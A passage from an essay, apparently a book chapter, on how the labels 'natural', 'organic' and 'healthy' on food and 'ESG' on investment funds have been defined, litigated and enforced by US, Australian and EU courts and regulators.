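The Minnesota judge in that headline did not wait. In his case, four buyers sued General Mills over Nature Valley granola bars sold in boxes labeled "Made with 100% Natural Whole Grain Oats". A laboratory had found 0.45 parts per million of glyphosate in the bars, or about 19 millionths of a gram in 42 grams of granola. Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Roundup, and farmers also spray it on oats to dry them before harvest.

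In 2017, Judge Michael Davis dismissed *In re General Mills Glyphosate Litigation*, partly because the box called only the oats natural, not the whole bar. He reasoned that oats with traces of glyphosate on them are still natural oats. He also thought it nearly impossible to make a processed food with no trace of any synthetic molecule.

Davis also based his decision on the federal rules for organic food, which allow pesticide residue up to 5% of the limit that the Environmental Protection Agency sets for ordinary food. Insurance Journal (2018) gives the agency's limit as 30 parts per million, so organic oats could contain up to 1.5 parts per million, more than three times the amount the laboratory found. Davis concluded that no reasonable buyer would expect "natural" food to meet a stricter residue limit than organic food.

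This comparison leaves out part of the organic rule. The 5% allowance is meant for residue that a farmer could not avoid, such as spray drifting from a neighbour's field. Organic farmers may not spray glyphosate on their oats at all, so if General Mills' suppliers did, the crop was not organic, however little residue remained. Someone who takes "natural" to describe how the oats were grown could therefore still feel misled, although she would also have to answer the judge's first reason.

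Davis did accept that the buyers faced a problem typical of credence claims. They wanted to buy the bars again if General Mills removed the glyphosate, but they could not tell whether it had without buying and testing more bars.

General Mills won that case but then agreed to take "100% Natural" off the oats to settle a parallel suit. Three campaign groups had brought that suit in a local court in Washington, DC, over the same laboratory result. When it settled in August 2018, the company maintained that the label was accurate and said it only wanted to avoid the cost and distraction of a lawsuit. Less than two weeks earlier, a jury had ordered Monsanto, the maker of the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, to pay $289 million to a groundskeeper with cancer, which made glyphosate harder to defend in public.

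The reported terms did not require farmers to stop spraying. The company could label bars made from the same oats "100 percent whole grain oats", so the word "natural" was gone but shoppers still had no information about the weedkiller. An earlier agreement over the same brand had done more to define "natural". The *2014 Settlement Agreement re* General Mills (2014), from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, barred the company from calling Nature Valley products "100% Natural" if they contained high-fructose corn syrup, maltodextrin or certain other artificially produced ingredients. That amounted to a small private definition of the word, but it bound only General Mills.

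The FTC meanwhile returned to the word it had abandoned in 1983, this time for cosmetics. In April 2016 it accused five sellers of skin cream, shampoo and sunscreen of advertising products as "all natural" or "100% natural" when they contained synthetic ingredients. Four settled, and agreed not to misrepresent their ingredients and to hold evidence for claims about them. Jessica Rich, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that the phrase meant "no artificial ingredients or chemicals". (Water is a chemical, so she presumably did not mean this literally.)

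The fifth company, California Naturel, fought the case. It admitted that 8% of its "all natural" sunscreen was dimethicone, a synthetic silicone, but argued that no regulation specified how much of a natural product had to be natural. Ramirez (2016), in *In the Matter of California Naturel, Inc*, agreed that no such regulation existed but ruled against the company because it had called the sunscreen "all natural" rather than just "natural", and buyers would take that to mean every ingredient was natural.

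California Naturel had also added a notice to its website disclosing the 8%, but it was at the bottom of the page, below the "Add to Cart" button, so a customer could buy the sunscreen without seeing it. The commissioners held that the notice did not correct the impression left by "all natural", although one of them, Maureen Ohlhausen, thought its effect needed a fuller hearing.

The decision leaves open what "natural" means in harder cases. If silicone is synthetic, a sunscreen with 8% silicone is clearly not *all* natural. But the decision does not help determine whether the company could have called the same sunscreen simply "natural", or "made with natural ingredients".

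### What the lawsuits settled

Courts have given "natural" a partial meaning. Traces of weedkiller below the official limits usually do not make the word false. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a New York case over "Florida's Natural" orange juice ended much like the granola case, and the judge pointed to how widely farmers use herbicides. But calling a product "all natural" is deceptive when it has a substantial ingredient that everybody agrees is synthetic.

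Many ordinary foods fall between these cases. Buyers often sue over citric acid, which occurs in lemons but is mostly made in factories by feeding sugar to mould. Perkins Coie describes a large number of suits in 2025, with mixed results, over citric acid, vitamin C and similar additives in juices, sauces and snacks. On 31 March 2025, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a case over a bagel dip labelled "No Artificial Flavors, Colors, or Preservatives" because the buyer had no facts to show that its citric acid was artificial. On the same day, a federal judge in New York let a similar case over a cheddar snack continue.

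In one of the newer suits, customers sued Celestial Seasonings, a tea company, over teas with "All Natural" flavours and citric acid, as The Daily Intake, a food law blog, reported in January 2026. In November a federal judge in Colorado refused to dismiss the case because the role of citric acid in the tea was a factual dispute, according to Law360's *Celestial Seasonings Can't Beat Tea Buyers' 'All Natural' Suit*. So 35 years after the FDA published its policy, a court still has to hear evidence about citric acid, one of the most common additives in supermarket food.

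Surveys of shoppers might have fixed the meaning of "natural" instead, but courts are picky about which surveys they accept. In a case over Del Monte's "Fruit Naturals" fruit cups, the buyer relied on surveys about "natural" food. According to Analysis Group, a consultancy, the Ninth Circuit rejected one because it asked about the adjective "natural" rather than the noun "naturals", and because it asked what the word should mean on a label rather than what it did mean on these cups. The second objection is fair, because people may want a word to mean something without believing that it does. The first is much weaker, since a company that puts "Naturals" on a fruit cup presumably hopes that shoppers will think of "natural".

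Some companies dropped the word, and they could usually do so without changing the recipe. Kraft, for instance, stopped calling Capri Sun drinks "natural" after a suit over corn syrup. Other companies now use phrases such as "made with simple ingredients" and "nothing artificial ever". But "natural" is still on enough packets to support a steady stream of lawsuits. Nobody seems to have a good count of labels before and after the lawsuits, so it is hard to say how far companies have moved away from the word.

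Lawsuits have sometimes changed a recipe. Buyers sued Quaker Oats over words such as "wholesome" on products containing partially hydrogenated oils, a source of harmful trans fats, and the company agreed in a settlement to remove the oils by the end of 2015. That demand was easier to specify because buyers could name the ingredient they wanted removed.

### How "organic" became a standard

Before 1990, "organic" was at some risk of ending up like "natural", because private groups and roughly twenty states had different standards for it. A company making soup from carrots grown in one state and onions from another could not be sure that both met the same standard, and a dishonest company could choose the loosest one.

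This hurt organic farmers, who usually harvest less per acre and spend more on labour, and so depend on a higher price. That price is harder to get when other sellers print "organic" on ordinary carrots. Organic farmers were in the same position as the careful oat farmers in Akerlof's problem, except that they were organised. Many already paid private certifiers, and their trade groups asked Congress for a national law. Conventional farmers had little reason to resist, because the law would bind only those who chose to use the word.

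No equivalent group pushed for a definition of "natural". Companies using the word ranged from granola makers to soft drink companies, and any real definition would have stopped some of them from using it. The Sugar Association did ask the FDA for a definition, but it wanted to exclude its competitors, the makers of corn syrup. By 2014, according to Arnold & Porter, many food companies hoped the government would step in and end the lawsuits. They wanted to protect themselves from customers rather than help customers tell products apart.

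The Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 required organic farmers to have a written plan, keep prohibited substances off their land for three years before harvest, and be certified by an approved body. It also created a board of farmers, food processors, environmentalists, scientists, consumer advocates and others to advise the USDA.

The department's first draft, in December 1997, was a definition that buyers of organic food would have rejected, because it did not rule out genetically modified crops, irradiated food or sewage sludge used as fertiliser. The draft drew more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile. The department withdrew it, excluded all three practices, and issued a final rule in December 2000, which took full effect in October 2002.

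The USDA and the FDA both asked the public about a contested word, but Congress had ordered the USDA to produce a standard, so it had to turn the objections into a new draft. The FDA had no such order, so in 1993 it could leave "natural" undefined after receiving conflicting comments.

The resulting standard is mostly about how people grow and process food. Its central part is the National List. Farmers may use any natural substance that the list doesn't prohibit, but only the synthetic substances it permits. For example, the list prohibits arsenic, which is natural, and allows certain synthetic soaps as insecticides. The advisory board reviews the entries every five years. Producers can label a processed food "organic" if at least 95% of its ingredients, excluding water and salt, are organic and the rest also follow the rules.

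The National List allows organic food to contain citric acid if manufacturers make it by fermentation, and also allows synthetic vitamin C. People can disagree with these decisions, but a maker of organic tea can look them up in a few minutes, whereas Celestial Seasonings has to argue about the same acid in court. The list only determines whether organic producers can use citric acid, not whether it is "really" natural.

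Enforcement of the organic standard starts with certifiers, which are private firms and state agencies that the USDA accredits. They review each farm's plan and records, inspect it every year, and test products from a sample of farms for residues. Neither the USDA nor the FDA has a certification process for "natural", according to Extension Foundation's *Navigating the Grocery Store Aisle*.

### Fake grain and tomatoes without soil

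Despite certification, Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain dealer, fraudulently sold about $142 million worth of grain as organic between 2010 and 2017, when most of it was not. Farmers fed much of the grain to chickens and cattle, whose eggs and meat were also sold as organic. A federal judge sentenced Constant to more than ten years in prison in 2019.

The fraud was simple and profitable because organic corn looks like ordinary corn but often sells for about twice as much. Constant had some certified land and used its paperwork to sell grain from elsewhere as organic. Each buyer saw a valid certificate and an invoice for a believable amount, so somebody had to add up the invoices across buyers to catch him.

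A farm with 1,000 certified acres that each yield 120 bushels of corn a year can honestly sell 120,000 bushels a year. If it sells 100,000 bushels to each of four buyers that year, at least 280,000 of the 400,000 bushels came from somewhere else, but no single buyer has a reason to be suspicious. Inspectors call comparing the amount sold with the amount the farm could have grown a mass-balance audit. It requires access to everyone's records but no laboratory.

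Imports were vulnerable for the same reason. In 2017 the *Washington Post* traced 36 million pounds of soybeans that left Ukraine as an ordinary crop, passed through Turkey, and reached California as organic. Many of the brokers and traders who handled such cargo did not need certification, so the chain of records had gaps.

A new enforcement rule, mandatory since March 2024, is meant to close those gaps. Most brokers and traders now need certification, and every organic shipment from abroad needs an electronic certificate. Certifiers must compare quantities, trace products back through the supply chain, and inspect at least 5% of their clients each year without warning. These measures address the methods Constant and the soybean traders used. It is too early to say how much fraud they have prevented, and it will be hard to measure because officials know only about the fraud they catch.

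The dispute over hydroponic crops concerns honest growers who raise tomatoes, berries and salad leaves in water or containers and feed them liquid nutrients. Many organic farmers think these crops cannot be organic, because the movement's founders cared above all about healthy soil and the 1990 law requires a crop farmer's plan to foster soil fertility. Hydroponic growers can reply that they use no prohibited pesticides, and that this is what most shoppers are paying for.

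In November 2017, the advisory board voted eight to seven against banning hydroponic crops. Some farmers responded in 2018 by founding the Real Organic Project, which puts an additional label on soil-grown food. Campaigners and several farms later sued the USDA, which argued that the soil requirement applies only to growers who use soil. An appeals court agreed with the USDA in 2022.

In Gallie's terms, this is a genuine contest over one concept, since both sides claim to follow the same early organic farmers. The contest continued after "organic" got a legal definition, but the definition changed where the argument happens and what is at stake, because the losing side must share the label, and its price, with competitors it considers illegitimate. Unlike a lawsuit over "natural", the dispute produced an answer that applies to every grower. A farmer who cares about soil may now prefer a newer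 word such as "regenerative", and Crawford (2026), in *HHS' RFK Jr supports organic as Trump administration backs regenerative agriculture*, reports that the federal government is giving that kind of farming more attention.

### A threshold for "healthy"

The FDA can define a word of praise when a law requires it to regulate nutrition claims, as it did when it first defined "healthy" in the 1990s. According to Negowetti, a "healthy" food had to be low in fat and contain limited cholesterol, and a single-item food also had to provide at least 10% of the recommended daily amount of one of several nutrients, such as iron or fibre.

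This rule relied on thresholds, an approach nutrition scientists have since moved away from. It set no limit on sugar, so a sweetened breakfast cereal with added vitamins could qualify, while salmon and almonds could not because of their fat. In 2015 the FDA told the snack company KIND to stop calling some of its nut bars healthy. KIND objected, and the agency reversed its decision a year later.

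The FDA replaced its definition of "healthy" in December 2024. A food must now contain a minimum amount from a recommended food group and stay below limits for added sugar, salt and saturated fat. A reference serving of breakfast cereal, for example, must contain at least three quarters of an ounce of whole grain and no more than 5 grams of added sugar, 230 milligrams of sodium and 1 gram of saturated fat. Nuts and salmon can qualify. Companies have until February 2028 to comply.

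The agency sets the reference serving itself, so a cereal maker cannot qualify as "healthy" just by recommending a smaller amount, as the washing powder makers did to qualify as "river-friendly". But the maker can still replace sugar with an artificial sweetener, which the rule does not limit. Many parents who buy "healthy" cereal would probably not consider that an improvement.

A second federal definition could soon contradict the first on such products. *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that the government released a draft definition of "ultraprocessed" food on 2 December 2026. The draft automatically covers any food with certified food dyes or non-sugar sweeteners, and may cover foods with chemical preservatives or additives that change flavour or texture. A cereal with an artificial sweetener could therefore be both "healthy"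 and "ultraprocessed".

The draft also comes closer than anything the government has published in years to describing what people dislike in food that isn't "natural". For now it is only a research definition, open for public comment for 30 days, and it does not restrict the use of the word "natural". But its section on additives will probably interest lawyers who represent tea drinkers.

### What shoppers get from each word

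Shoppers think both words mean more than they do. In a 2016 Consumer Reports survey, 73% of people looked for "natural" products, and many wrongly believed the word ruled out synthetic or highly processed ingredients (Genetic Literacy Project, *What's a 'natural' food?*, 2017). In 2021 the food industry's information council, IFIC, found that a third of Americans regularly bought food because of the word, and that most considered an "all natural" product healthier than another with identical nutrition facts (*What is Natural?*).

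The organic label is a better guide than "natural" to what buyers care about, but it does not cover everything. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 55% of Americans said that organic produce was healthier than conventional produce, but the organic standard does not measure health. When Agriculture Secretary Dan Glickman announced the final rule in 2000, he said that "the organic label is a marketing tool" and that it made no statement about safety or nutrition. The label is more informative about pesticides, which are a large part of why people buy organic. The USDA tested 571 samples of organic produce in 2010 and 2011 and found that 96% were within the 5% residue limit, including more than half with no detectable residue.

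That test is also fairly good evidence that "organic" affects what farmers do, although some would have farmed this way without a federal standard. Organic sales grew from about $11 billion in 2004 to an estimated $27 billion in 2012, and the extra food had to either come from certified farms or be fraudulently labeled. There is much less evidence that "natural" has changed farming or recipes. Lawsuits over the word have mostly led to label changes and payments, such as the $9 million PepsiCo agreed to pay over "all natural" Naked Juice.

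An organic claim can be checked, but often not by the shopper herself. She can look up a farm's certificate in a public database and pay a laboratory to test for pesticides, but she cannot tell whether the farmer rotated his crops. For that she depends on a certifier, whom the farmer pays. With "natural", by contrast, she can read on the packet that her tea contains citric acid, but she has no standard to compare it with.

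Sellers also exploit the two labels in different ways. A dealer who wants the organic price for ordinary corn has to falsify records, and the rules now give inspectors more ways to catch him. A company can benefit from the word "natural" without breaking any specific rule. At worst, it faces a lawsuit, settles, and changes the wording on the box.

This leaves honest organic farmers competing with "natural" producers, who don't have to meet the organic standard. In dismissing the granola case, Judge Davis quoted an earlier ruling that consumers generally either confuse "natural" with "organic" or hold "organic" to a higher standard. Consumers who confuse the two can get what seems to be the same promise for less money, because "natural" producers don't pay a certifier and may spray their fields. An Organic Consumers Association report put "natural" foods at about 10% of US grocery sales in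 2013, and organic products at about 5%.

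## What did regulators punish when "ESG" had no definition?

Fund managers sold "ESG" much as granola makers sold "natural". Customers wanted it, and no law defined it. Savers use the term (environmental, social and governance) for at least two things. Some want their fund manager to consider pollution, strikes or a weak board before buying shares, because they think these can damage a company's profits. Others don't want to own businesses they object to, however profitable. If a manager studies an oil company's climate risks, decides that the share price already reflects them, and buys the shares, that satisfies the first group but not savers who object to oil.

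The main enforcement cases did not depend on the thresholds that regulators later set for some fund names, or on the legal categories that the European Union created for funds. A judge had no statutory definition for deciding whether a fund was really "ESG". She could not have relied on ESG rating agencies either, because they disagree about the same companies.

### Two raters, opposite rankings

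*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG rating agencies, sorting their 709 indicators into a common set of categories to see where their scores differed. According to MIT Sloan, an earlier version of the study with five agencies found an average correlation of 0.61 between their ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's correlate at 0.99.

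Rating agencies disagree because they count different attributes (scope), score the same attribute differently (measurement), and give it a different share of the total (weight), and any one of these differences can reverse a ranking.

Suppose an agency scores a cement maker and a clothing chain from 0 to 10 on emissions and on labour practices, then averages the two. The cement maker gets 4 for emissions and 9 for labour, because it has excellent written policies on how to treat its staff. The clothing chain gets 8 and 4. The cement maker wins by 6.5 to 6.0. A second agency needs to change only one thing to put the clothing chain first:

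| What the second agency does differently | Cement maker | Clothing chain |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: scores labour by injuries and complaints instead of written policies (5 and 6) | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Scope: adds lobbying as a third, equal item (3 and 8) | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Weight: counts emissions for 60% and labour for 40% | 6.0 | 6.4 |

In the real ratings, Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the disagreement to measurement (how agencies count), 38% to scope (what they count) and only 6% to weight. This is a little surprising if "ESG" is a contested concept in Gallie's sense, since he expected people to argue about how to rank the parts of an achievement. A law that fixed the list of attributes and their weights would leave more than half of the disagreement in place, although the three sources are intertwined and the split is only approximate.

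Measurement also depends partly on judgment. The same study found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences how it scores the company in individual categories. An agency that thinks highly of the cement maker may score its injury record more generously.

More research may not make the agencies' ratings agree. Berg (2025), in a later piece also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, points out that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome, whereas a credit rating can be checked against whether the borrower repays. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making the agencies use one standard, because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate and would discourage anyone from improving it. They do think the scores contain useful information, particularly about share returns. But if a regulator took a fund to court and relied on one agency's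 low scores, the fund's lawyers would probably cite another agency's high ones.

### Reviews that nobody did

The SEC set up an ESG task force in March 2021. It first penalized a money manager over the issue in May 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *BNY Mellon to Pay $1.5 Million to SEC for ESG Fund Labels* (2022).

The SEC had less to prove than the shareholders who sued Cruise and GitLab. Under the Investment Advisers Act, it has to show only that a manager was negligent, not that the manager lied or was reckless. A separate rule requires managers to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, so a manager can break the law by neglecting its own procedures even if the SEC proves no false statement. All five American firms below settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested those findings.

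BNY Mellon's fund business told other investment firms that each security its analysts considered "must have an ESG quality review" before purchase. Specialist staff at an affiliated company wrote these reviews and scored each issuer from 1 to 10. The SEC's *In the Matter of BNY Mellon Investment Adviser, Inc* (2022) found that 67 of the 185 investments one fund made between January 2019 and March 2021 had no score at the time of purchase (or within 30 days, for corporate bonds). BNY Mellon paid $1.5 million.

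The six funds in the case did not have to avoid companies with bad scores. BNY Mellon ran separate "Sustainable" funds for that. A manager could have given a company 1 out of 10 and then bought its shares without breaking BNY Mellon's promise of a review.

The next case, against the fund arm of Goldman Sachs, depended even more on paperwork. Goldman's sales material described an ESG questionnaire as a tool that informed "stock selection and portfolio construction". The firm's written policy required analysts to complete one for each company before buying its shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs Asset Management, L.P.* (2022) records that in August 2018, almost three months after Goldman launched an emerging markets fund, analysts had completed questionnaires for 34 of its 79 positions. Some staff thought the questionnaire was optional, and others thought they could fill it in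 after the purchase.

The SEC acknowledged that Goldman had researched the companies' ESG records in other ways. Until 2019 the emerging markets fund's only shareholder was a Goldman affiliate, so that fund had no outside investors to mislead before then. The agency charged Goldman only with breaking the rule on written policies, and the penalty was $4 million.

In December 2019 the US business of DWS, a German fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, paid an industry magazine to publish an interview headed "When ESG is in your DNA". In it, a senior executive said of the firm's ESG Engine, a tool that rates companies from A to F, "Every DWS investment team uses it to make investment decisions for their portfolio." The firm's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the magazine printed "every" and nobody at DWS noticed.

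According to the SEC's *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), DWS had no formal way to tell whether its staff consulted the tool. Some senior portfolio managers had never heard of the policy that required them to consider ESG, or did not know whether it applied to them. For a time, the team responsible for the policy was one employee in Frankfurt. When a larger team checked a sample of research notes from 2020, about 54% of the notes on shares and 21% of those on bonds mentioned ESG. DWS still left the policy on its website. It paid $19 million in this case and $6 million in a separate case about money-laundering controls.

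DWS replied in its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements* that the SEC had not found that its staff failed to integrate ESG, only that the firm lacked processes to prove that they did. That is a fair reading of the order. An analyst could have thought hard about a company's emissions without writing anything down. But DWS had told customers that its analysts were required to include ESG in their research reports, and customers had no other way of knowing that the analysts had considered it.

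### A percentage and a list of exclusions

Between 2020 and 2022, Invesco told clients that between 70 and 94 percent of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated", according to Newsfile's *SEC Charges Invesco Advisers for Making Misleading Statements About Supposed Investment Considerations* (2024), a reprint of the SEC's announcement. But about a third of the assets it counted were in passive exchange-traded funds, which buy whatever is in an index. Managers of such funds don't consider ESG when buying unless the index selects for it, and many of Invesco's passive funds followed ordinary indexes. Excluding that third would reduce a claim of 90 percent to about 60 percent.

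Simpson Thacher's *Adviser Settles ESG Greenwashing Violations* (2025) adds that Invesco had coined the term "ESG integration" but never defined it in its policies, and that senior members of its index team had objected to counting the passive funds as ESG-integrated. Invesco paid $17.5 million to settle.

WisdomTree told investors in the prospectuses of its three ESG funds that companies involved in fossil fuels or tobacco were "excluded regardless of revenue measures", a promise that an outsider could check against a list of holdings. To find such companies, it bought three of a research firm's five datasets on the fossil fuel business: Arctic drilling, thermal coal and oil sands. It did not buy "Shale Energy" or "Oil and Gas". It tried to fill the gap with a second supplier's list of energy companies, but that list left out gas utilities.

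The SEC's *In the Matter of WisdomTree Asset Management, Inc* (2024) lists fund holdings that included a railway that hauled coal and crude oil, several gas distributors, and an internet retailer whose many products included tobacco. When a research firm improved its tobacco data in 2020, WisdomTree's model marked 35 of the funds' positions for sale at once. WisdomTree paid $4 million.

In Australia, regulators brought similar cases, but judges made the findings. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) started with Mercer, which manages pension savings. Mercer offered seven "Sustainable Plus" investment options to people "deeply committed to sustainability" and said the options excluded alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels, according to Manifest's *Mercer faces $11.3m penalty over greenwashing* (2024). In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities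 and Investments Commission v Mercer Superannuation (Australia) Limited* (2024), Mercer admitted that the options included investments in all three industries. ASIC had counted 15 fossil fuel companies, 15 alcohol companies and 19 gambling companies. The penalty was A$11.3 million.

Vanguard's Australian business ran an "Ethically Conscious" bond fund of about A$1 billion and said it screened out issuers with significant business in certain industries. Justice Michael O'Bryan found that nobody had researched or screened about 74% of the fund by market value, according to Professional Planner's *Vanguard fined $12.9m for poor screening of ESG fund* (2024). Many of those bonds might have passed the screen. The regulator, ASIC, had asked for a A$21.6 million penalty, but the judge fined Vanguard A$12.9 million after a 25% discount for cooperation, according to the law firm Ashurst.

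The pension fund Active Super told members that it eliminated investments in gambling, coal mining and oil tar sands, and later said the same of Russia, while it still held some of each. When the Australian regulator ASIC sued, the fund argued that it owned some of these shares only indirectly, through pooled funds. The judge thought that an ordinary member would not draw that distinction. In *ASIC v LGSS Pty Ltd (No 3)* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia ordered the fund's trustee, LGSS, to pay a penalty of A$10.5 million.

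### Did anyone rule on virtue?

In each of these cases, a firm described a procedure, a percentage or an exclusion, and the regulator compared that with what the firm did. None of the regulators had to say that a fund was not green enough. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Levies $19‑Million Fine on Deutsche Bank Subsidiary* concludes that American managers need not have an ESG policy, but must follow any they have and be able to prove that they did.

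Four of the cases fit less neatly than the others, and a German one hardly fits at all.

WisdomTree never defined "fossil fuels" for its investors, so the SEC had to decide what the phrase covered. The SEC's reading was broad enough to include a steelmaker that owned 49% of a company with oil and gas reserves. WisdomTree had told the funds' board that it screened out companies with "any involvement", which supports a broad reading, though a fund manager could reasonably say that most people would not call a steelmaker a fossil fuel company because of that stake. The SEC was also interpreting a description of a business, which is a much smaller task than deciding whether the business is good.

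The judge in the Active Super case did something similar when deciding what it means to have "eliminated" an investment. In Invesco's case, "ESG integrated" was undefined, so the SEC had to decide what integration meant. It used a sense Invesco itself had given the term, that managers consider ESG when they invest. An index fund that ignores ESG fails almost any version of that definition.

"Ethically conscious" is closer to pure praise, yet the Federal Court of Australia held Vanguard liable over a fund with that name in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd* (2024). The court tied the phrase to Vanguard's own explanation that the fund tracked a particular index with exclusions. Because the failure was in the screening, the judge did not need to decide what makes an investment ethical.

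The best counterexample is the second penalty against DWS. In April 2025, prosecutors in Frankfurt fined the firm €25 million for negligently failing to supervise its marketing. DWS had claimed to be a "leader" in ESG and had called ESG "an integral part of our DNA", and the prosecutors said these claims did not correspond to reality. An American court would quite likely have called both phrases puffery. The SEC had quoted the DNA headline in its own order, but based its case on the word "every" and on DWS's published policy.

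The prosecutors compared DWS's slogans with how far the firm had got in changing its business, and they treated "leader" as a claim about that progress. They did not say that DWS had bought the wrong shares. DWS accepted the fine, so no judge had to decide how much ESG a firm needs before it can truthfully say that ESG is part of its DNA. The case shows that prosecutors can punish a vague boast when a firm falls far enough short of it, but a rival still doesn't know how much progress it needs to make before it can call itself a leader.

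No regulator in these cases punished a firm that followed its stated procedure but built a portfolio its customers would have disliked. The first saver, who wanted her manager to consider certain risks, got some protection because regulators checked whether managers had done so. The second saver got some protection only when a fund had named the businesses it would avoid.

### Keeping promises or making smaller ones

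A firm whose statement does not match its conduct can change either one, and supporters of these cases can point to firms that changed their conduct. By February 2020, Goldman's analysts were completing their questionnaires as the policy required. BNY Mellon's affiliate made the quality review compulsory for every share purchase in July 2020, and DWS added a compulsory ESG section to its research report template in September 2021. Investors can now put more trust in a fund's statement that it reviews every company.

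However, all three firms made these changes before the SEC penalised them. It is unclear from the orders whether they acted because they knew investigators were coming or because their own compliance staff had found the problem. The changes also concern what staff write down, and none of the orders reports that a fund sold any shares because of a review it had previously skipped.

The opposing reading is that managers learned to promise less, and WisdomTree is the clearest example. The SEC states that the company rewrote its prospectuses in November 2022 in response to an SEC examination, so the cause is clear in this case. WisdomTree dropped the phrase "regardless of revenue measures" and defined fossil fuel activities as "Arctic Oil Gas, Oil Sands, or Thermal Coal", matching the three data sets it had been buying all along. It also warned that it did not independently verify its suppliers'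 data. The funds could then keep holding gas utilities under the name "ESG", and the American fund did so until WisdomTree closed all three in February 2024.

Invesco also retreated. It told ESG Today (*SEC Fines Invesco $17.5 Million for Misleading ESG Investing Claims*) that it had not published firm-wide figures for ESG integration since late 2022, so clients no longer get the inflated percentage or an accurate one in its place.

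The two firms had quite different financial incentives. In 2019, an internal Invesco analysis found that clients with at least $370 billion were "at risk" of leaving, which made ESG commercially important. Assuming fees of 0.3% a year, those clients were worth about $1.1 billion a year, and Invesco's penalty equaled less than six days of that revenue, though the clients might have stayed without the claim. WisdomTree's three funds held about $138 million in total in March 2020. At the same rate, they would earn about $414,000 a year, so the penalty equaled nearly ten years of fees. A large firm could therefore regard the penalty as a modest cost of keeping its clients, while a small fund has little reason to risk promising an ambitious exclusion that depends on someone else's data.

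On this evidence the second reading seems somewhat stronger, at least for the United States. Rewriting a prospectus takes lawyers a few days, while screening out every gas distributor requires better data and shrinks the list of shares a fund can buy. A smaller promise still has some value, because a saver who read WisdomTree's revised prospectus could learn that the fund might hold gas companies and choose another. But that helps only savers who read prospectuses, and the front still had "ESG" on it.

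The pressure on American firms has since weakened. Crowell & Moring's *SEC ESG Enforcement Is Still Alive* (2024) notes that the SEC had already dissolved its ESG task force when it charged Invesco in November 2024, and takes the case as a sign that such enforcement would continue. After the administration changed, the agency stopped its court defense of the climate disclosure rule for companies in March 2025, and in June it withdrew a 2022 proposal that would have made funds and advisers explain in a standard form how they use ESG.

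The ban on misleading clients and the rule on written policies never mentioned ESG, so enforcing them does not depend on a task force. A manager who writes that every share gets an ESG review still breaks the law if staff skip a third of the reviews. That risk is much smaller if the policy says only that the firm "may consider" ESG factors, because this wording commits staff to almost nothing.

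## What happened when regulators set thresholds for sustainable funds?

In 2024 the European Union set minimum standards for funds with words such as "ESG" or "sustainable" in their names. This went further than holding funds to their own promises, which cannot make them promise more. Managers whose funds fell short could change the funds' holdings or their names, and many changed the names.

### How a disclosure duty became a label

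The EU had started with disclosure. Its Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), adopted in 2019 and applied since March 2021, sorts funds by how much their managers must explain. Under Article 6, the manager of any fund must explain how it handles sustainability risks, such as a flood that could close a factory, or why it considers them irrelevant. Article 8 covers funds that promote environmental or social characteristics, and their managers must also explain how the funds achieve them. Article 9 covers funds whose objective is sustainable investment, and their managers must disclose the most detail.

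Article 8 set no minimum percentage and banned no industry. An Article 8 fund could promote lower emissions and still hold an oil company, as long as the company was well governed. Salespeople needed a short way to rank funds, so they used the article numbers, calling Article 8 funds "light green" and Article 9 funds "dark green". The articles became de facto labels, meaning legal categories that buyers and sellers use as marks of quality even though they were written for another purpose. Renew Europe's *Green finance reform* (2026), a press release from the political group of the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the law, accepts that the market turned a transparency rule into a sustainability label.

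The regulation defines a sustainable investment as one in an activity that contributes to an environmental or social goal, does no significant harm to any other such goal, and belongs to a well-governed company. EU officials had explained that an Article 9 fund should hold only such investments, apart from cash and hedges. More detailed reporting forms were due in January 2023, so managers would soon have to show that nearly every holding in their Article 9 funds qualified. According to the fund data company Morningstar, they moved 307 funds, with about €175 billion in assets, from Article 9 down to Article 8 in the last three months of 2022. Amundi, Europe's largest fund manager, downgraded almost all of its Article 9 funds.

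A manager could downgrade a fund without changing its holdings, so an investor who bought a dark green fund in spring could own a light green one by Christmas. The new label may have been more accurate, but some managers downgraded only out of caution about a definition they did not understand.

In April 2023 the European Commission told fund managers that they could choose their own method for deciding which investments were sustainable, provided they disclosed it. Suppose a fund invests equally in 50 companies, each of which earns 20% of its revenue from green products. The fund is 100% sustainable if the manager counts a whole company as sustainable once its green revenue reaches 20%, but only 20% sustainable if the manager counts just the green revenue. Either method could comply, so a saver could learn very little from comparing two funds' percentages.

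### ESMA's rules for fund names

Most savers see a fund's name before they see anything about Article 8. The share of the EU's standard retail funds with an ESG term in their names rose from 5% in 2019 to 15% by mid-2024, according to a study by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2025) of how its naming guidelines affected the market. ESMA coordinates the EU's national market regulators.

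Managers had a good reason to add these words. In an earlier study summarised in slides from ESMA (2026), funds that added an ESG term attracted 9% more inflows, or 16% more if the term was environmental. Managers may have added the terms when demand was already rising, so the terms may not explain the whole increase. Still, the finding casts doubt on the puffery defence's assumption that reasonable buyers ignore vague praise.

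ESMA published its guidelines on fund names on 14 May 2024. New funds had to follow them from November 2024, and existing funds had until 21 May 2025. The guidelines are not a statute, but national regulators and fund managers must make every effort to comply with them. They sort words into groups and attach stricter conditions to some groups than to others:

| Words in the name | Share that must serve the fund's stated aims | Companies the fund must exclude | Further condition |
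|---|---|---|---|
| "Transition", "social", "governance" | 80% | Controversial weapons, tobacco, violators of UN or OECD standards of conduct | For "transition", a clear and measurable path |
| "ESG", "green", "climate", "impact" | 80% | The same, plus certain fossil fuel companies | For "impact", a positive and measurable effect |
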